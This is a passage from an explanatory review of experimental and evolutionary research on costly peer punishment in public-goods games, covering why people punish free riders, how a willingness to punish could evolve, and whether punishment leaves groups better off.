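Confusion is a weaker explanation for the punishment, because punishers mostly targeted low contributors and potential free riders expected them to. But ten rounds may be too few to show whether punishment between strangers would fade with long experience.

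The folk theorem and the theory that selfish players cooperate to pass for cooperators cannot explain last-round punishment either, because both rely on future rounds. They could still explain some of the punishment in the earlier rounds of fixed groups.

The results don't refute backward induction, which shows only what would happen if everyone were selfish and knew it. They are also compatible with many players being selfish. Without punishment, 53 percent of players in reshuffled groups and 20 percent in fixed groups contributed nothing in more than half of the rounds. When punishment was possible, these players contributed 10 to 12 tokens more, as a selfish person should when free riding becomes expensive. The experiments also don't resolve the second-order free-rider problem, since players had no way to respond to those who left the punishing to others.

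### Why do people punish?

Fehr and Gächter thought punishers were angry. They asked 33 students who had not taken part in the experiment to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 francs. When the other three members had contributed 14, 16 and 18, the median student rated their anger at 6 out of 7. When the others had contributed 3, 5 and 7, the median fell to 4. Students who imagined being the free rider expected similar anger from the others, with medians of 7 and 4.

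Anger therefore rose with the size of the shortfall, as punishment did. This fits the theory but does not prove it, because the students were rating imaginary situations and had nobody to punish. A dislike of unequal earnings could also explain the punishment, since a free rider who contributes much less than the others also earns much more than they do.

Researchers have had trouble separating these two motives. Falk and colleagues concluded from earlier experiments that people punish partly to make outcomes fairer and partly because they object to unfair intentions. *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment* (Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026) reviews later work and describes the evidence as mixed. Some experiments suggest that retaliation against free riders matters more, while others suggest that dislike of inequality does. In one study cited in the review, Fowler and colleagues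 found that people were more willing to punish high earners than low contributors.

Andersson and colleagues tried to separate the motives by reducing inequality before anyone could punish. They had 320 participants in Nice play a single round in groups of four. In half the groups, each player started with 240 units of money. In the other half, the players started with 43, 146, 251 and 520. After players contributed, a tax in half the groups of each kind took the same proportion of everyone's money and shared the proceeds equally. In an unannounced punishment stage, each player then received 60 extra units and could spend them on punishment at a ratio of 3. The game ended after this stage, so punishers could not deter free riding or improve anyone's later behaviour.

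If people punish free riders because they dislike inequality, the tax should reduce punishment, especially among those who dislike inequality most. Neither prediction held. The amount of punishment did not differ significantly between the four versions of the game. Participants who had shown a stronger dislike of inequality in an earlier questionnaire did not punish free riders more. Among participants with generous preferences, those who disliked inequality more punished slightly less.

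An analysis that Andersson and colleagues had not planned gave some support to inequality aversion. When players started with unequal amounts and paid no tax, free riders received about 3.1 more units of punishment for each extra 100 units they held. With the tax, the increase was 0.7 units and was not statistically significant. Participants whose questionnaire answers showed a stronger inclination to retaliate also punished more, whichever version they played.

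The study is therefore evidence against inequality aversion as the main motive, but inequality aversion may still play a smaller role. The questionnaire may not measure the kind that leads to punishment, and the sample was too small to detect weak effects. It is also unclear how equal the tax made people. The article gives a tax rate of 1.3, which would leave those who had been richest with the least. If that is a misprint for a lower rate, considerable inequality may have remained.

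### From giving to harvesting

In the Fehr and Gächter game, the group always does best when everyone contributes their full endowment. The best choice is less simple in most commons. A fishing community, for example, has to find a level of harvesting somewhere between nothing and everything.

Cason and Gangadharan (2015), in *Promoting cooperation in nonlinear social dilemmas through peer punishment*, tested punishment in two games where the best choice lies in the middle of the range, a public-goods game and a harvesting game. Both used groups of four, ten rounds and a punishment ratio of 3. Punishment increased cooperation in both games, but not by enough to raise earnings. In the harvesting game, selfish players would use 8 tokens each, while the group would do best if each player used 5. Players used an average of 7.3 tokens without punishment and 6.8 with it. Cason and Gangadharan suggest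 that players found it harder to work out the best choice and coordinate on it.

Their two games had different payoffs, so the effects of punishment in them are hard to compare. Kingsley (2015), in *Peer punishment across payoff equivalent public good and common pool resource experiments*, repeated the study with games whose payoffs matched. In both, players had 50 experimental dollars, and the group did best if each put 25 into a group account. Selfish players would put in too little in the public-goods game (10) and too much in the harvesting game (40). In either game, they would earn 90 a round instead of the possible 112.5.

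Punishment had almost the same effect in both games. Averages over 15 rounds were as follows:

| Game | Punishment | Average in group account | Share of the way from selfish play to the best choice | Earnings after punishment costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | No | 17.2 | 48% | $20.64 |
| Public goods | Yes | 20.8 | 72% | $19.01 |
| Harvesting | No | 33.2 | 45% | $20.54 |
| Harvesting | Yes | 29.5 | 70% | $17.25 |

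Each condition had only eight groups, so a modest difference between the games could have gone undetected. Earnings fell by a statistically significant amount in both games.

The payoff structure in Kingsley's games helps explain why greater cooperation did not raise net earnings. Losses grow with the square of the distance from the best choice for the group, so moving halfway there from selfish play recovers three-quarters of the possible gain. Groups without punishment had already moved nearly halfway, so punishment could add little. It raised average earnings by only about 55 cents in each game, before subtracting its costs.

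Punishment seems no less effective when players take from a common account than when they give to it, at least when the payoffs are simple. In *Peer Punishment in Repeated Isomorphic Give and Take Social Dilemmas*, Ramalingam, Morales and Walker (2018) had groups of four play 20 rounds of either giving or taking tokens, with identical incentives. Punishment raised the average amount in the account from 42 to 63 tokens out of 80 in the giving game, and from 30 to 69 in the taking game. After the costs of punishment, earnings rose only in the taking game. Players punished low contributors more often in that game, and groups without punishment cooperated less, so there was more to gain.

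The evidence from commons with more realistic payoffs is less encouraging. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment in which punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, whether or not players could also talk. Talking was significantly more effective than punishment. Ostrom and colleagues also found that talking helped, but in their experiments fines brought a further gain once players had talked.

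## Could a willingness to punish evolve?

An angry temper can make a threat credible, but carrying out the threat still reduces the angry person's earnings. In evolutionary models, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the alternatives, either because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others imitate them. Within a group, people who only contribute earn more than people who contribute and punish. Punishers should therefore become rarer in every group, and once they are gone, free riders should replace the remaining contributors.

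In this version of the second-order free-rider problem, whether a behaviour spreads depends only on how much it earns. The problem therefore applies to generous and angry people as well as selfish ones, and it does not require anyone to reason backwards.

### Punishing costs less as free riders disappear

In 2003, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson argued in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* that the punishers' disadvantage can become very small. In their model, each contributor pays c to produce a benefit b, which the whole group shares. Punishers contribute too, and then take p/n from each free rider at a cost to themselves of k/n, where n is the size of the group. If x is the share of members who only contribute and y the share who also punish, the average payoffs are:

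| Type | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Contributor who does not punish | b(x + y) − c |
| Free rider | b(x + y) − py |
| Punisher | b(x + y) − c − k(1 − x − y) |

Everyone receives the same b(x + y), so differences in payoff come from the other terms. Suppose c is 0.2 and p is 0.8. A free rider saves 0.2 by not contributing but loses 0.8y to punishment, so free riding is worse than contributing once punishers exceed a quarter of the group. If k is 0.2 and 2 percent of the group are free riders, punishing them lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004.

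In a group without punishers, contributors always earn 0.2 less than free riders, however many people contribute. In a group with 2 percent free riders, punishers earn only 0.004 less than other contributors, a fiftieth of that difference. A force too weak to sustain contributing by itself might therefore be strong enough to sustain punishment, which would then sustain contributing. Without such a force, even a loss of 0.004 will slowly reduce the number of punishers until free riding is again more profitable than contributing.

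### Competition between groups

Boyd and his co-authors proposed that a willingness to punish could evolve through group selection. Richerson and colleagues (2003) use this term for selection on heritable differences between any units larger than the individual. These differences can be cultural, since people learn customs from one another and pass them on.

The simulation had 128 groups, one of which started with punishers and the rest with free riders. People tended to imitate those who earned more, mostly in their own group but sometimes in another. Groups also came into conflict, and a group with fewer free riders was more likely to win and replace its rival. Punishment spread from the group that started with it and sustained cooperation in conditions where competition between groups alone could not.

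Cooperation still broke down when groups were too large or migration between them was too frequent. Group selection depends on differences between groups. Migration reduces those differences, and large groups are less likely than small ones to differ much by chance.

The result also depends on punishers losing almost nothing when nearly everyone contributes. When the simulation imposed a fixed loss on punishers, however few free riders there were, punishment no longer helped cooperation evolve. Monitoring often brings this kind of loss. Someone who guards an irrigation channel at night loses sleep whether or not anybody tries to steal water.

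Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, simulated a different process, in which punishers expel people who shirk. Those expelled live alone for a while before another group admits them. Selfish members work only as much as the risk of expulsion makes worthwhile. In a single closed group, the only stable outcome is that everyone is selfish, because cooperators who never punish gradually replace the punishers, and selfish members then replace those cooperators.

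With 20 groups of 20 people and movement between them, a population that started out entirely selfish eventually came to contain roughly equal numbers of punishers, selfish members and cooperators who never punished. Cooperators could not displace punishers everywhere, because a group that lost its punishers filled up with shirkers, which hurt its cooperators too. Bowles and Gintis say the result does not require group extinctions. But groups with fewer than six members disbanded, and people from the largest groups took their place, so the success of whole groups still played a part.

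### Punishment can preserve harmful customs

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two models from Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. In one, punished free riders start to contribute. If a punisher gains more from this than it loses by punishing, the population settles into a mixture of punishers, contributors who do not punish, and free riders. Punishers do well while they are rare, but once they are common, other contributors can leave the punishing to them.

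In the other model, punishers also punish anyone who fails to punish. This removes the advantage of second-order free riding, but the same threat can enforce any behaviour. Suppose a custom costs each member of a group of four 5 tokens and benefits nobody. If each of the other three takes 4 tokens from anyone who abandons the custom, a member who abandons it saves 5 tokens but loses 12. If they also take 4 tokens each from anyone who fails to punish, punishing is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 12 tokens. The custom can last indefinitely, although every member would be better off without it.

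Punishment can therefore explain why a norm persists without explaining why it is cooperative. Many theorists again turn to competition between groups to explain the cooperation. If punishment maintains different customs in different groups, the groups whose customs happen to be cooperative should prosper and spread.

### Copying the majority

People may also punish because most of those around them do. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, modelled people who mostly copy whoever earns most but also have some tendency to copy the majority. Let p now be the share of people who behave in a certain way, D the payoff advantage of that behaviour, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and α the strength of conformity. In each period, p changes by

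p(1 − p) × [(1 − α)D + α(2p − 1)]

The second term in the brackets is positive when the behaviour is in the majority. Without punishment, contributing has the largest possible disadvantage, so D is −1. Even if nearly everyone contributes, conformity can sustain contributing only if α is above one half. Henrich and Boyd consider this implausible, because people who conformed so strongly would never adopt a useful new practice.

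Punishing needs much less support from conformity. If everyone intends to contribute, punishers act only when somebody fails to contribute by mistake. The necessary α is then roughly the error rate multiplied by the cost of punishing, divided by the cost of being punished. If people make mistakes 2 percent of the time and punishing costs a quarter as much as being punished, an α of about 0.005 is enough.

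Punishing people who fail to punish requires even less conformity, because it is necessary only when one person fails to contribute and another fails to punish them. With enough levels of punishment, conformity of any strength can stabilise the highest level, which makes punishing at the lower levels worthwhile. It is doubtful that people use these higher levels. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) noted in *Via Freedom to Coercion* that experimental evidence of people punishing non-punishers seemed to be lacking. The version with a single level of punishment still requires some conformity, though it does not depend on people punishing non-punishers.

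Henrich and Boyd regard the effect on cooperation as a side effect of conformity. With a single level of punishment, people would have slightly higher genetic fitness if they contributed but left the punishing to others. Conformity survives because copying the majority is usually an easy way to learn what to eat, whom to marry and much else, and people cannot easily tell which situations are exceptions.

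### Letting people opt out

Conformity works against any behaviour that is still rare. A lone punisher in a population of free riders also has to punish everyone, which greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff. Hauert and colleagues found that punishers can nevertheless become established if people are free to stay out of the common project.

The main example has 100 people, each of whom can live on a safe income of 1. In each period, five people chosen at random may give up that income to play a public-goods game. Contributing costs 1, and the participants equally share three times the total contributed. Each punisher can then fine each free rider 1, at a cost of 0.3 per fine. People tend to imitate those who earn more, and occasionally someone tries another strategy at random.

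Without punishment, the population cycles through contributing, free riding and opting out. If all five people in a group contribute, each earns 2, but a free rider among four contributors earns 2.4 while each contributor earns only 1.4. Free riding spreads until participants earn nothing, and people then do better by opting out for a safe income of 1. Once most people have opted out, the few who still take part play in very small groups. In a group of two, a contributor gets back 1.5 for each 1 contributed, so even a selfish person gains by contributing. Contributors become common, the groups grow, and people again gain by free riding.

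Punishers can enter when most people have opted out, because there is then hardly anyone to punish. Once punishers are common, free riders cannot return, because a free rider among four punishers earns 2.4 and loses 4 in fines. Contributors who do not punish earn as much as punishers while there are no free riders, so they can take over only by luck, and a single such contributor has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. If that happens, free riders can return and the cycle starts again.

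The table gives the share of time that the population spends with nearly everyone following each strategy.

| Version of the game | Punishers | Other contributors | Free riders | Nonparticipants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Optional, without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Optional, and punishers also fine nonparticipants | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

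Fining people who opt out makes it harder for punishers to become established, because they then face a population full of people to punish.

The model fits only some kinds of collective action. People who stay out must receive none of the benefit, which rules out pure public goods such as national defence. Hauert and colleagues mention the climate as a project that nobody can leave. Opting out must also be better than taking part in a group of free riders. Finally, two contributors must be able to produce as much per person as a large group, which may be true of sharing food but not of building a fort. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) still presents optional participation as one possible route and describes the emergence of peer punishment as much debated.

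### Punishing only with enough support

Punishers could avoid the disadvantage of being rare by waiting until they had enough allies. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models groups of 18 people who interact for 25 periods on average. At the start, punishers give up some of their payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others signal too, they contribute and punish anyone who does not. Otherwise they do neither, and lose only what they gave up to signal. Signalling has to reduce payoffs enough to deter people who would signal and then leave the punishing to others.

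The model also assumes that each punisher loses less when more people punish together, since a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to fight back. Each punisher's loss falls with the square of the number of punishers. If one person acting alone would lose 1 unit, four people acting together would lose 1/16 each, or 1/4 in total.

Suppose punishers act only when their group has at least four of them. In a group with exactly four punishers, cooperation would end if any of them stopped punishing, so each does better by continuing. In a group with five or more, a punisher who stopped would avoid the burden of punishing and still benefit from the cooperation. Punishers therefore become more common only until their gains in groups with exactly four punishers balance their losses in other groups. Contributors who never punish can replace the free riders in this model, but they cannot drive out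 the punishers.

A rare punisher in a randomly formed group usually finds no allies and wastes the signal. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles therefore assumed that group members were slightly related, with a relatedness of 0.07, their rough estimate for human foraging groups. Punishers could then spread from very low numbers if contributing produced four times what the contributor gave up and the required number of punishers was between two and four. They could not if contributing produced only twice what the contributor gave up. Without the savings from punishing together, punishers would also have to be much more common before selection favoured them.

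In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) found that successive groups of players learned to coordinate their punishment of free riders. Each group of ten undergraduates played ten rounds, exchanged messages and could punish free riders, and the effect of the punishment depended on how many players joined in. The group then passed on written advice to the next, or some of its members stayed on. Coordinated punishment can therefore spread as a custom, but the students may already have been willing to punish, so the experiment does not explain where that willingness came from.

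### When anyone can punish anyone

The optional and coordinated models let contributors punish free riders but do not let free riders punish contributors. People sometimes punish others who contributed at least as much as they did, which is called antisocial punishment. *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removed the restriction. In its version of the optional game, each person contributes, free rides or stays out, and also decides separately whether to punish each of those three types. That makes 24 strategies instead of the usual four.

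Across 100,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs, people cooperated an average of 34 percent of the time without punishment. When only contributors could punish, and could punish only free riders, cooperation rose to 87 percent. With all 24 strategies, it fell back to 34 percent. Punishment protected every strategy against the one that would otherwise replace it, so contributors could keep out free riders, free riders could keep out nonparticipants, and nonparticipants could keep out contributors. Strategies that punished contributors (40 percent) were about as common as those that punished free riders (41 percent).

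Most of the antisocial punishment came from nonparticipants, who seem to have little obvious reason to punish contributors to a project they stayed out of. Rand and Nowak acknowledge this but report that, in the model, nonparticipants who punish contributors outcompete those who don't. They also found some support in an online experiment, where people who had chosen the safe income in an optional game punished high contributors more in a later compulsory game. García and Traulsen replied in 2012 that cooperation can still evolve in the optional game if free riders can punish contributors but nonparticipants cannot.

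In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) then tried 65 strategies in a game with central sanctions. Players could fund fines for free riders, fines for contributors, both or neither. If they had to decide whether to contribute without knowing which fines existed, allowing fines for contributors reduced cooperation. If they could see the fines first, cooperation survived, because many players contributed only when there was a fine for free riding. In the main example, 23 percent of players paid for that fine, and 73 percent of groups of five contained at least one of them.

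This answers the objection for sanctions that people can see in advance, but not for ordinary peer punishment. García and Traulsen say that peer punishers would need to send an honest signal before the game to achieve the same effect. The 2010 model of coordinated punishment includes such a signal, but *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) argues that this is not enough. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021), Salahshour found that punishment could evolve without group selection or other outside help, again in a model where people pay into a common fund for punishment.

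### Punishment that benefits the punisher

Krasnow and colleagues think theorists turned to group selection too quickly. In their simulations, punishers make up what they lose by punishing, because people who have been punished contribute whenever they meet the same punisher again. Each individual inherits one probability of punishing a free rider and another of contributing without pressure, and both can change freely over 10,000 generations.

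In one example, a contributor gives up 1 unit of payoff, and each of the five group members receives 0.8. A punisher loses 1 unit and the free rider loses only 0.9, so a punisher cannot gain an advantage just by harming a rival. But if the free rider contributes from then on, the punisher recovers the loss after two more meetings, and the two can expect to meet about 50 times. The average probability of punishing rose from 10 to about 20 percent, and the probability of contributing without pressure rose to about 90 percent. When individuals could not remember who had punished them, punishment almost disappeared.

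Second-order free riders did not destroy cooperation, because punishers gained more from punishing than they lost by it. Nobody had to punish every free rider. If four members each punish 20 percent of the time, a free rider has a 59 percent chance of being punished by at least one of them. In groups of 20, punishing with a probability of about 10 percent was enough to produce cooperation rates of 90 percent or more.

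These simulations favour punishers in two ways. Individuals always give in to someone who has punished them, so free riders who ignore punishment cannot evolve. Nobody can punish contributors either, which Krasnow and colleagues leave for future work. The simulations show that a willingness to punish can evolve without group selection if punishment reliably changes behaviour, but they do not test whether punishment would still work if free riders could evolve resistance to it.

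### Habits from repeated dealings

If punishing evolved because it benefited the punisher in later meetings, it is less clear why people punish strangers they will never meet again. One explanation is that they are applying habits or emotions that suit repeated dealings but bring no benefit in a single encounter.

Mistakenly punishing a stranger can cost less than failing to punish someone in a lasting relationship. In the four-player game with a punishment ratio of 3, turning a free rider into a contributor costs just over 4 tokens and earns the punisher 8 in every later round, or 72 over nine rounds. Someone who cannot tell whether the relationship will last those nine rounds would gain on average by punishing if the chance that it will is more than about 6 percent. Someone who habitually punished free riders would sometimes waste money on strangers but could still do better overall than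 someone who never punished.

On this view, strong reciprocity can be a real motive even though it evolved through weak reciprocity. Last-round punishment shows that people will punish at a loss, but it doesn't show that their ancestors did so or that groups of such people outcompeted others. In Rand and Nowak's model of the compulsory game, the most common strategy is to free ride and punish contributors, so they also conclude that the preferences seen in compulsory experiments must have evolved in somewhat different conditions.

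Fehr and Gächter's players punished a given shortfall less in reshuffled groups than in fixed ones, but they still punished. This does not fit a simple version of the hypothesis, in which people treat every encounter as a lasting one. It is compatible with a habit that adjusts only partly to the circumstances.

Two experiments on why punishment evolved support different explanations. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) compared the theory that punishment evolved to uphold group norms with the theory that it evolved to increase the punisher's own gains from cooperation. Wherever the predictions differed, participants behaved as the theory of personal gain predicted. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) confirmed two predictions of cultural group selection. When their group was competing with another,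 people were more willing to punish free riders but no more willing to punish contributors. However, competition can also give each member more to gain from the others' contributions, so the second experiment is weaker evidence for group selection than the first is for personal gain.

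## Does punishment leave the group better off?

In laboratory experiments, punishment usually raises contributions, but groups that can punish often end up with less money than groups that cannot. Yet if competition between groups favoured people who punish, groups with punishers should have prospered more than groups without them.

### How contributions can rise while earnings fall

In the four-player game, each extra token contributed makes the group 0.6 tokens richer. At a punishment ratio of 3, each token spent on punishment makes the group 4 tokens poorer, because the punisher loses 1 and the target loses 3. A token of punishment therefore leaves the group better off only if it raises contributions by more than about 6.7 tokens.

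Suppose a group would contribute 40 of its 80 tokens a round without punishment and 60 with it. Before the costs of punishment, its earnings would rise from 104 to 116 tokens. If the members spend 1 token a round on punishment, they keep 112, which is more than the 104 they would earn without it. If they spend 4, they keep 100 and are worse off, even though they contribute 50% more.

In the second case, normalized efficiency falls from 0.50 to 0.42, even though the group now contributes 75 percent of its endowment. When nobody punishes or rewards, normalized efficiency equals the share of the endowment that the group contributes, so these contributions alone would give an efficiency of 0.75. Punishment has therefore destroyed about a third of what the group could have gained by cooperating fully.

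Many studies use a simpler measure of efficiency, which divides a group's earnings by what it would earn under full cooperation. This can mislead when comparing different games. Alsobay and colleagues point out that a group that contributes nothing scores 0.5 if the experimenter doubles contributions and 0.25 if the experimenter quadruples them, even though the players behave identically. Normalized efficiency is 0 in both cases. It falls below 0 if a group contributes little and punishes a lot, and it can exceed 1 if players can also reward one another.

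### Cheap and expensive punishment

The punishment ratio affects how much a group loses by deterring a free rider. To cancel a lone free rider's gain of 12 tokens, the others must spend 12 tokens at a ratio of 1 but only 3 at a ratio of 4. Including the free rider's loss, the group loses 24 tokens at a ratio of 1 and 15 at a ratio of 4.

*A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) tested ratios from 1 to 4 in a game with the same payoffs. In the experiment, 120 people in England played ten rounds in fixed groups, with six groups for each ratio and six without punishment.

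| Punishment ratio | Group's loss from cancelling a lone free rider's gain | Contributions over the ten rounds | When total earnings overtook those of groups without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Fell | Not within ten rounds |
| 2 | 18 | Stayed roughly constant | Round 9 |
| 3 | 16 | Rose | Round 7 |
| 4 | 15 | Rose | Round 4 |

In the last two rounds, 75 percent of players contributed everything when the ratio was 4, compared with 2 percent when nobody could punish. But contributions started at similar levels in all versions, so groups with punishment earned less in the first round. They took time to make up this loss, and never did when the ratio was 1.

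Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, also varied the cost of punishing and the amount deducted from the person punished. Their participants included both students and non-students. Cooperation collapsed under some of the conditions they tested.

A group can also end up worse off if punishment is too cheap. In Baum and Richerson's experiments, when punishment was free, members sometimes punished free riders so severely that their group earned less than groups whose members paid 1 cent to punish.

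### Do winners punish?

By 2008, the evidence suggested that punishment rarely raised average earnings. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) counted eight earlier experiments. Punishment had lowered average earnings in four of them, including those by Egas and Riedl and by Fehr and Gächter (*Altruistic Punishment in Humans*). It had made no significant difference in three and had raised earnings in only one, by Nikiforakis and Normann.

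Dreber and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with 104 participants from colleges around Boston. In each round of a two-player game, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate, defect or punish. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the other player 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting took 1 unit from the other player. Punishing cost 1 unit and made the other player lose 4. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another round.

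The option to punish raised the share of cooperative decisions from 21 to 52 percent in one version of the game and from 43 to 60 percent in the other, but average earnings did not change significantly in either. Players who punished more earned less. In the version where cooperating gave the other player 2 units, the five highest earners never punished.

Frequent punishers may have earned less because they met worse partners, so Dreber and colleagues looked at how players responded when a partner defected. Players who tended to punish earned less, while the most successful players tended to defect in return. This is a correlation, because the players chose their own strategies, but it makes bad luck with partners a less likely explanation. Dreber and colleagues concluded that punishment may have evolved for some purpose other than cooperation, such as establishing dominance.

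*When Punishment Pays* objects that this game leaves out the main reason to punish, which is to single out a free rider without hurting the other contributors. A player with only one partner can do that by no longer cooperating. Dreber and colleagues' players also could not cooperate in any round in which they punished, whereas players in a public-goods game contribute first and punish afterwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that punishment is a poor strategy between two people, but weak evidence about groups.

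### Ten rounds and fifty rounds

Dreber and colleagues acknowledged that punishment might raise earnings in longer experiments. Later in 2008, the economists Gächter, Renner and Sefton reported that it did. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes their experiment, in which 207 people played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Each player received 20 tokens a round, the marginal per capita return was 0.5 and the punishment ratio was 3. Players knew the number of rounds in advance.

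Each extra token contributed in this game makes the group 0.5 tokens richer, so the changes in contributions and earnings that Yong gives imply a rough cost for punishment. The figures are in tokens per player per round, compared with games of the same length without punishment.

| Effect of punishment | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +3.6 | +9.6 |
| Earnings before the costs of punishment | +1.8 | +4.8 |
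| Costs of punishing and being punished | −6.5 | −1.8 |
| Net earnings | −4.7 | +3.0 |

The longer game helped in two ways: punishment raised contributions more, and it cost much less per round.

Spreading the early losses over more rounds explains only part of this. In their first ten rounds, players in the 50-round game already contributed more, punished less and earned more than players in the 10-round game. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news release from the University of Nottingham, explains that when players expected to stay together for a long time, the mere possibility of punishment was usually enough to make them contribute. Earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round, but Gächter argued that this matters little in practice because real relationships seldom have a fixed end.

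*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a similar pattern in a later experiment. Groups with punishment earned less than the others in the early rounds, but their earnings then rose steadily. Earnings did not rise steadily in groups with no way to sanction anyone.

### One experiment with 360 conditions

Each of these experiments varied only one or two features of the game, so none could show whether the number of rounds matters more than the punishment ratio, or whether the effect of one depends on the other.

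Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, only partly solve this problem. Alsobay and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues as consistent with their finding that punishment raises cooperation, but higher cooperation doesn't imply higher earnings. Jin and colleagues published another meta-analysis in 2024, on how structural features of social dilemmas affect cooperation. The pooled studies also differ in their procedures, participants and payoffs, often in ways that nobody recorded, and researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished.

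Alsobay and colleagues instead varied 14 features within a single experiment, which *Science* published in April 2026. Groups had between 2 and 20 players and played between 1 and 30 rounds. The experiment also varied:

- whether players could punish, what punishing cost and how much it took from the target
- whether players could reward one another, and how much a reward was worth
- whether players could talk in a chat window
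- whether they could see one another's earnings, and who had punished or rewarded whom
- whether they knew how many rounds there would be
- whether they could contribute any amount or had to choose between everything and nothing
- whether their tokens started in a private account or in the common fund
- the marginal per capita return.

Alsobay and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves. The first covered 320 conditions, with only one group in each, to sample as many different games as possible. The second covered 20 new games, each with and without punishment, and had 8 to 12 groups in each of the 40 conditions. They publicly registered these conditions and the sample sizes before running the second wave.

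In the first wave, groups without punishment contributed 73 percent of their endowment and reached a normalized efficiency of 0.71, almost as much as their contributions allowed. Groups with punishment contributed 80 percent but reached only 0.63, so punishment destroyed far more than the extra contributions were worth. (The comparison is approximate, because some groups could also reward one another.)

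In the second wave, contributions rose from 74 to 82 percent and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in efficiency runs from a loss of 0.087 to a gain of 0.001, so the true average effect could be a substantial loss or almost nothing. This average also depends on how often each kind of game appears in the sample. Alsobay and colleagues chose the games' features to cover the range of possible games, and there is no reason to expect real groups to face the same mix of games.

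### How large are the differences between settings?

Alsobay and colleagues report effects of punishment on normalized efficiency ranging from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain. In the four-player game, the 43 percent gain, from 0.56 to 0.80, would increase the group's earnings by only about 11 percent. The 44 percent loss, from 0.78 to 0.44, would reduce them by about 14 percent.

The first wave had only one group in each condition, so Alsobay and colleagues sorted similar games into 20 clusters to estimate these effects. The largest gain was in a cluster of eight games and was several times its standard error. The largest loss was in a cluster of six, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that punishment had no effect there.

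The second wave gives better evidence because it had more groups in each condition. Its largest loss was again 44 percent, but its largest gain was 29 percent. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that about 37 percent of the variation between the 20 effects reflected real differences between the games, with the rest due to chance. The most extreme estimates are likely to be exaggerated, since some are extreme partly by luck. Still, statistical tests in both waves indicated that the effect of punishment varies between settings.

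### Predicting when punishment helps

If punishment helps in some settings and harms in others, a good theory should predict which. Alsobay and colleagues tested whether statistical models could do this. Each model had to predict a group's efficiency with punishment from the features of the game and the efficiency that groups achieved without punishment. They fitted five models to 150 pairs of groups from the first wave, then tested them on the 20 new games in the second. They used the simpler measure of efficiency for this test because experts would be familiar with it.

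The best model was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks the weights of uninformative features. It also let the effect of each feature depend on one other feature at a time. Its typical error was 4.5 percentage points of efficiency, compared with 6.6 for predicting the first-wave average for every game and 7.1 for assuming that punishment had no effect.

The researchers gave the same task to 53 academics and 500 members of the public, who also saw how efficient each game was without punishment. The academics' average forecast was off by 6.5 points and the public's by 6.4, so neither group did much better than predicting the same average every time. None of the 553 forecasters beat the best model.

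This comparison is only limited evidence against experts. Only six of the academics had published on public-goods games, and the others came from a general pool of social scientists. The typical academic spent about half a minute on each forecast. The best forecaster, a member of the public, did almost exactly as well as the model. With only 20 games to predict, the model's advantage over the academics was just short of statistical significance. The test does show that the effects of punishment are regular enough for a fairly simple model to learn something about them.

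### Why communication matters most

To find out which features the model relied on, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time across the 20 test games and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled |
|---|---|
| Whether players could talk | 60% |
| Whether tokens started in a private account or the common fund | 18% |
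| Number of rounds | 11.5% |
| Whether players could reward one another | 4.6% |
| Punishment ratio | About 0% |

Communication was also the most important feature in the other four models. When players could talk, predicted efficiency with punishment was higher. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking helps groups agree on what each member should contribute and what deserves punishment. Players who talk can also coordinate, so that they do not punish one free rider too heavily while another escapes. The experiment did not test these explanations, but they fit Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's finding that fines left groups poorer unless players could also talk.

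The 60 percent figure may overstate how much communication improves punishment itself, because groups that talk tend to cooperate more even without punishment. The model's inputs included each game's efficiency without punishment, so it could adjust for this, but in the first wave that measurement came from a single group and was therefore unreliable. The model may have used communication partly as a better indicator of how cooperative a game was in general.

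The second most important feature, whether tokens start in the common fund or in private accounts, has received much less attention, as MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) notes. Starting tokens in the common fund made punishment work better if players could withdraw any amount, but worse if they had to withdraw everything or nothing. The first result agrees with Ramalingam and colleagues' experiment, in which punishment raised net earnings only when players took tokens from a common account. Nobody has a good explanation for the second result.

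### Why did the punishment ratio predict so little?

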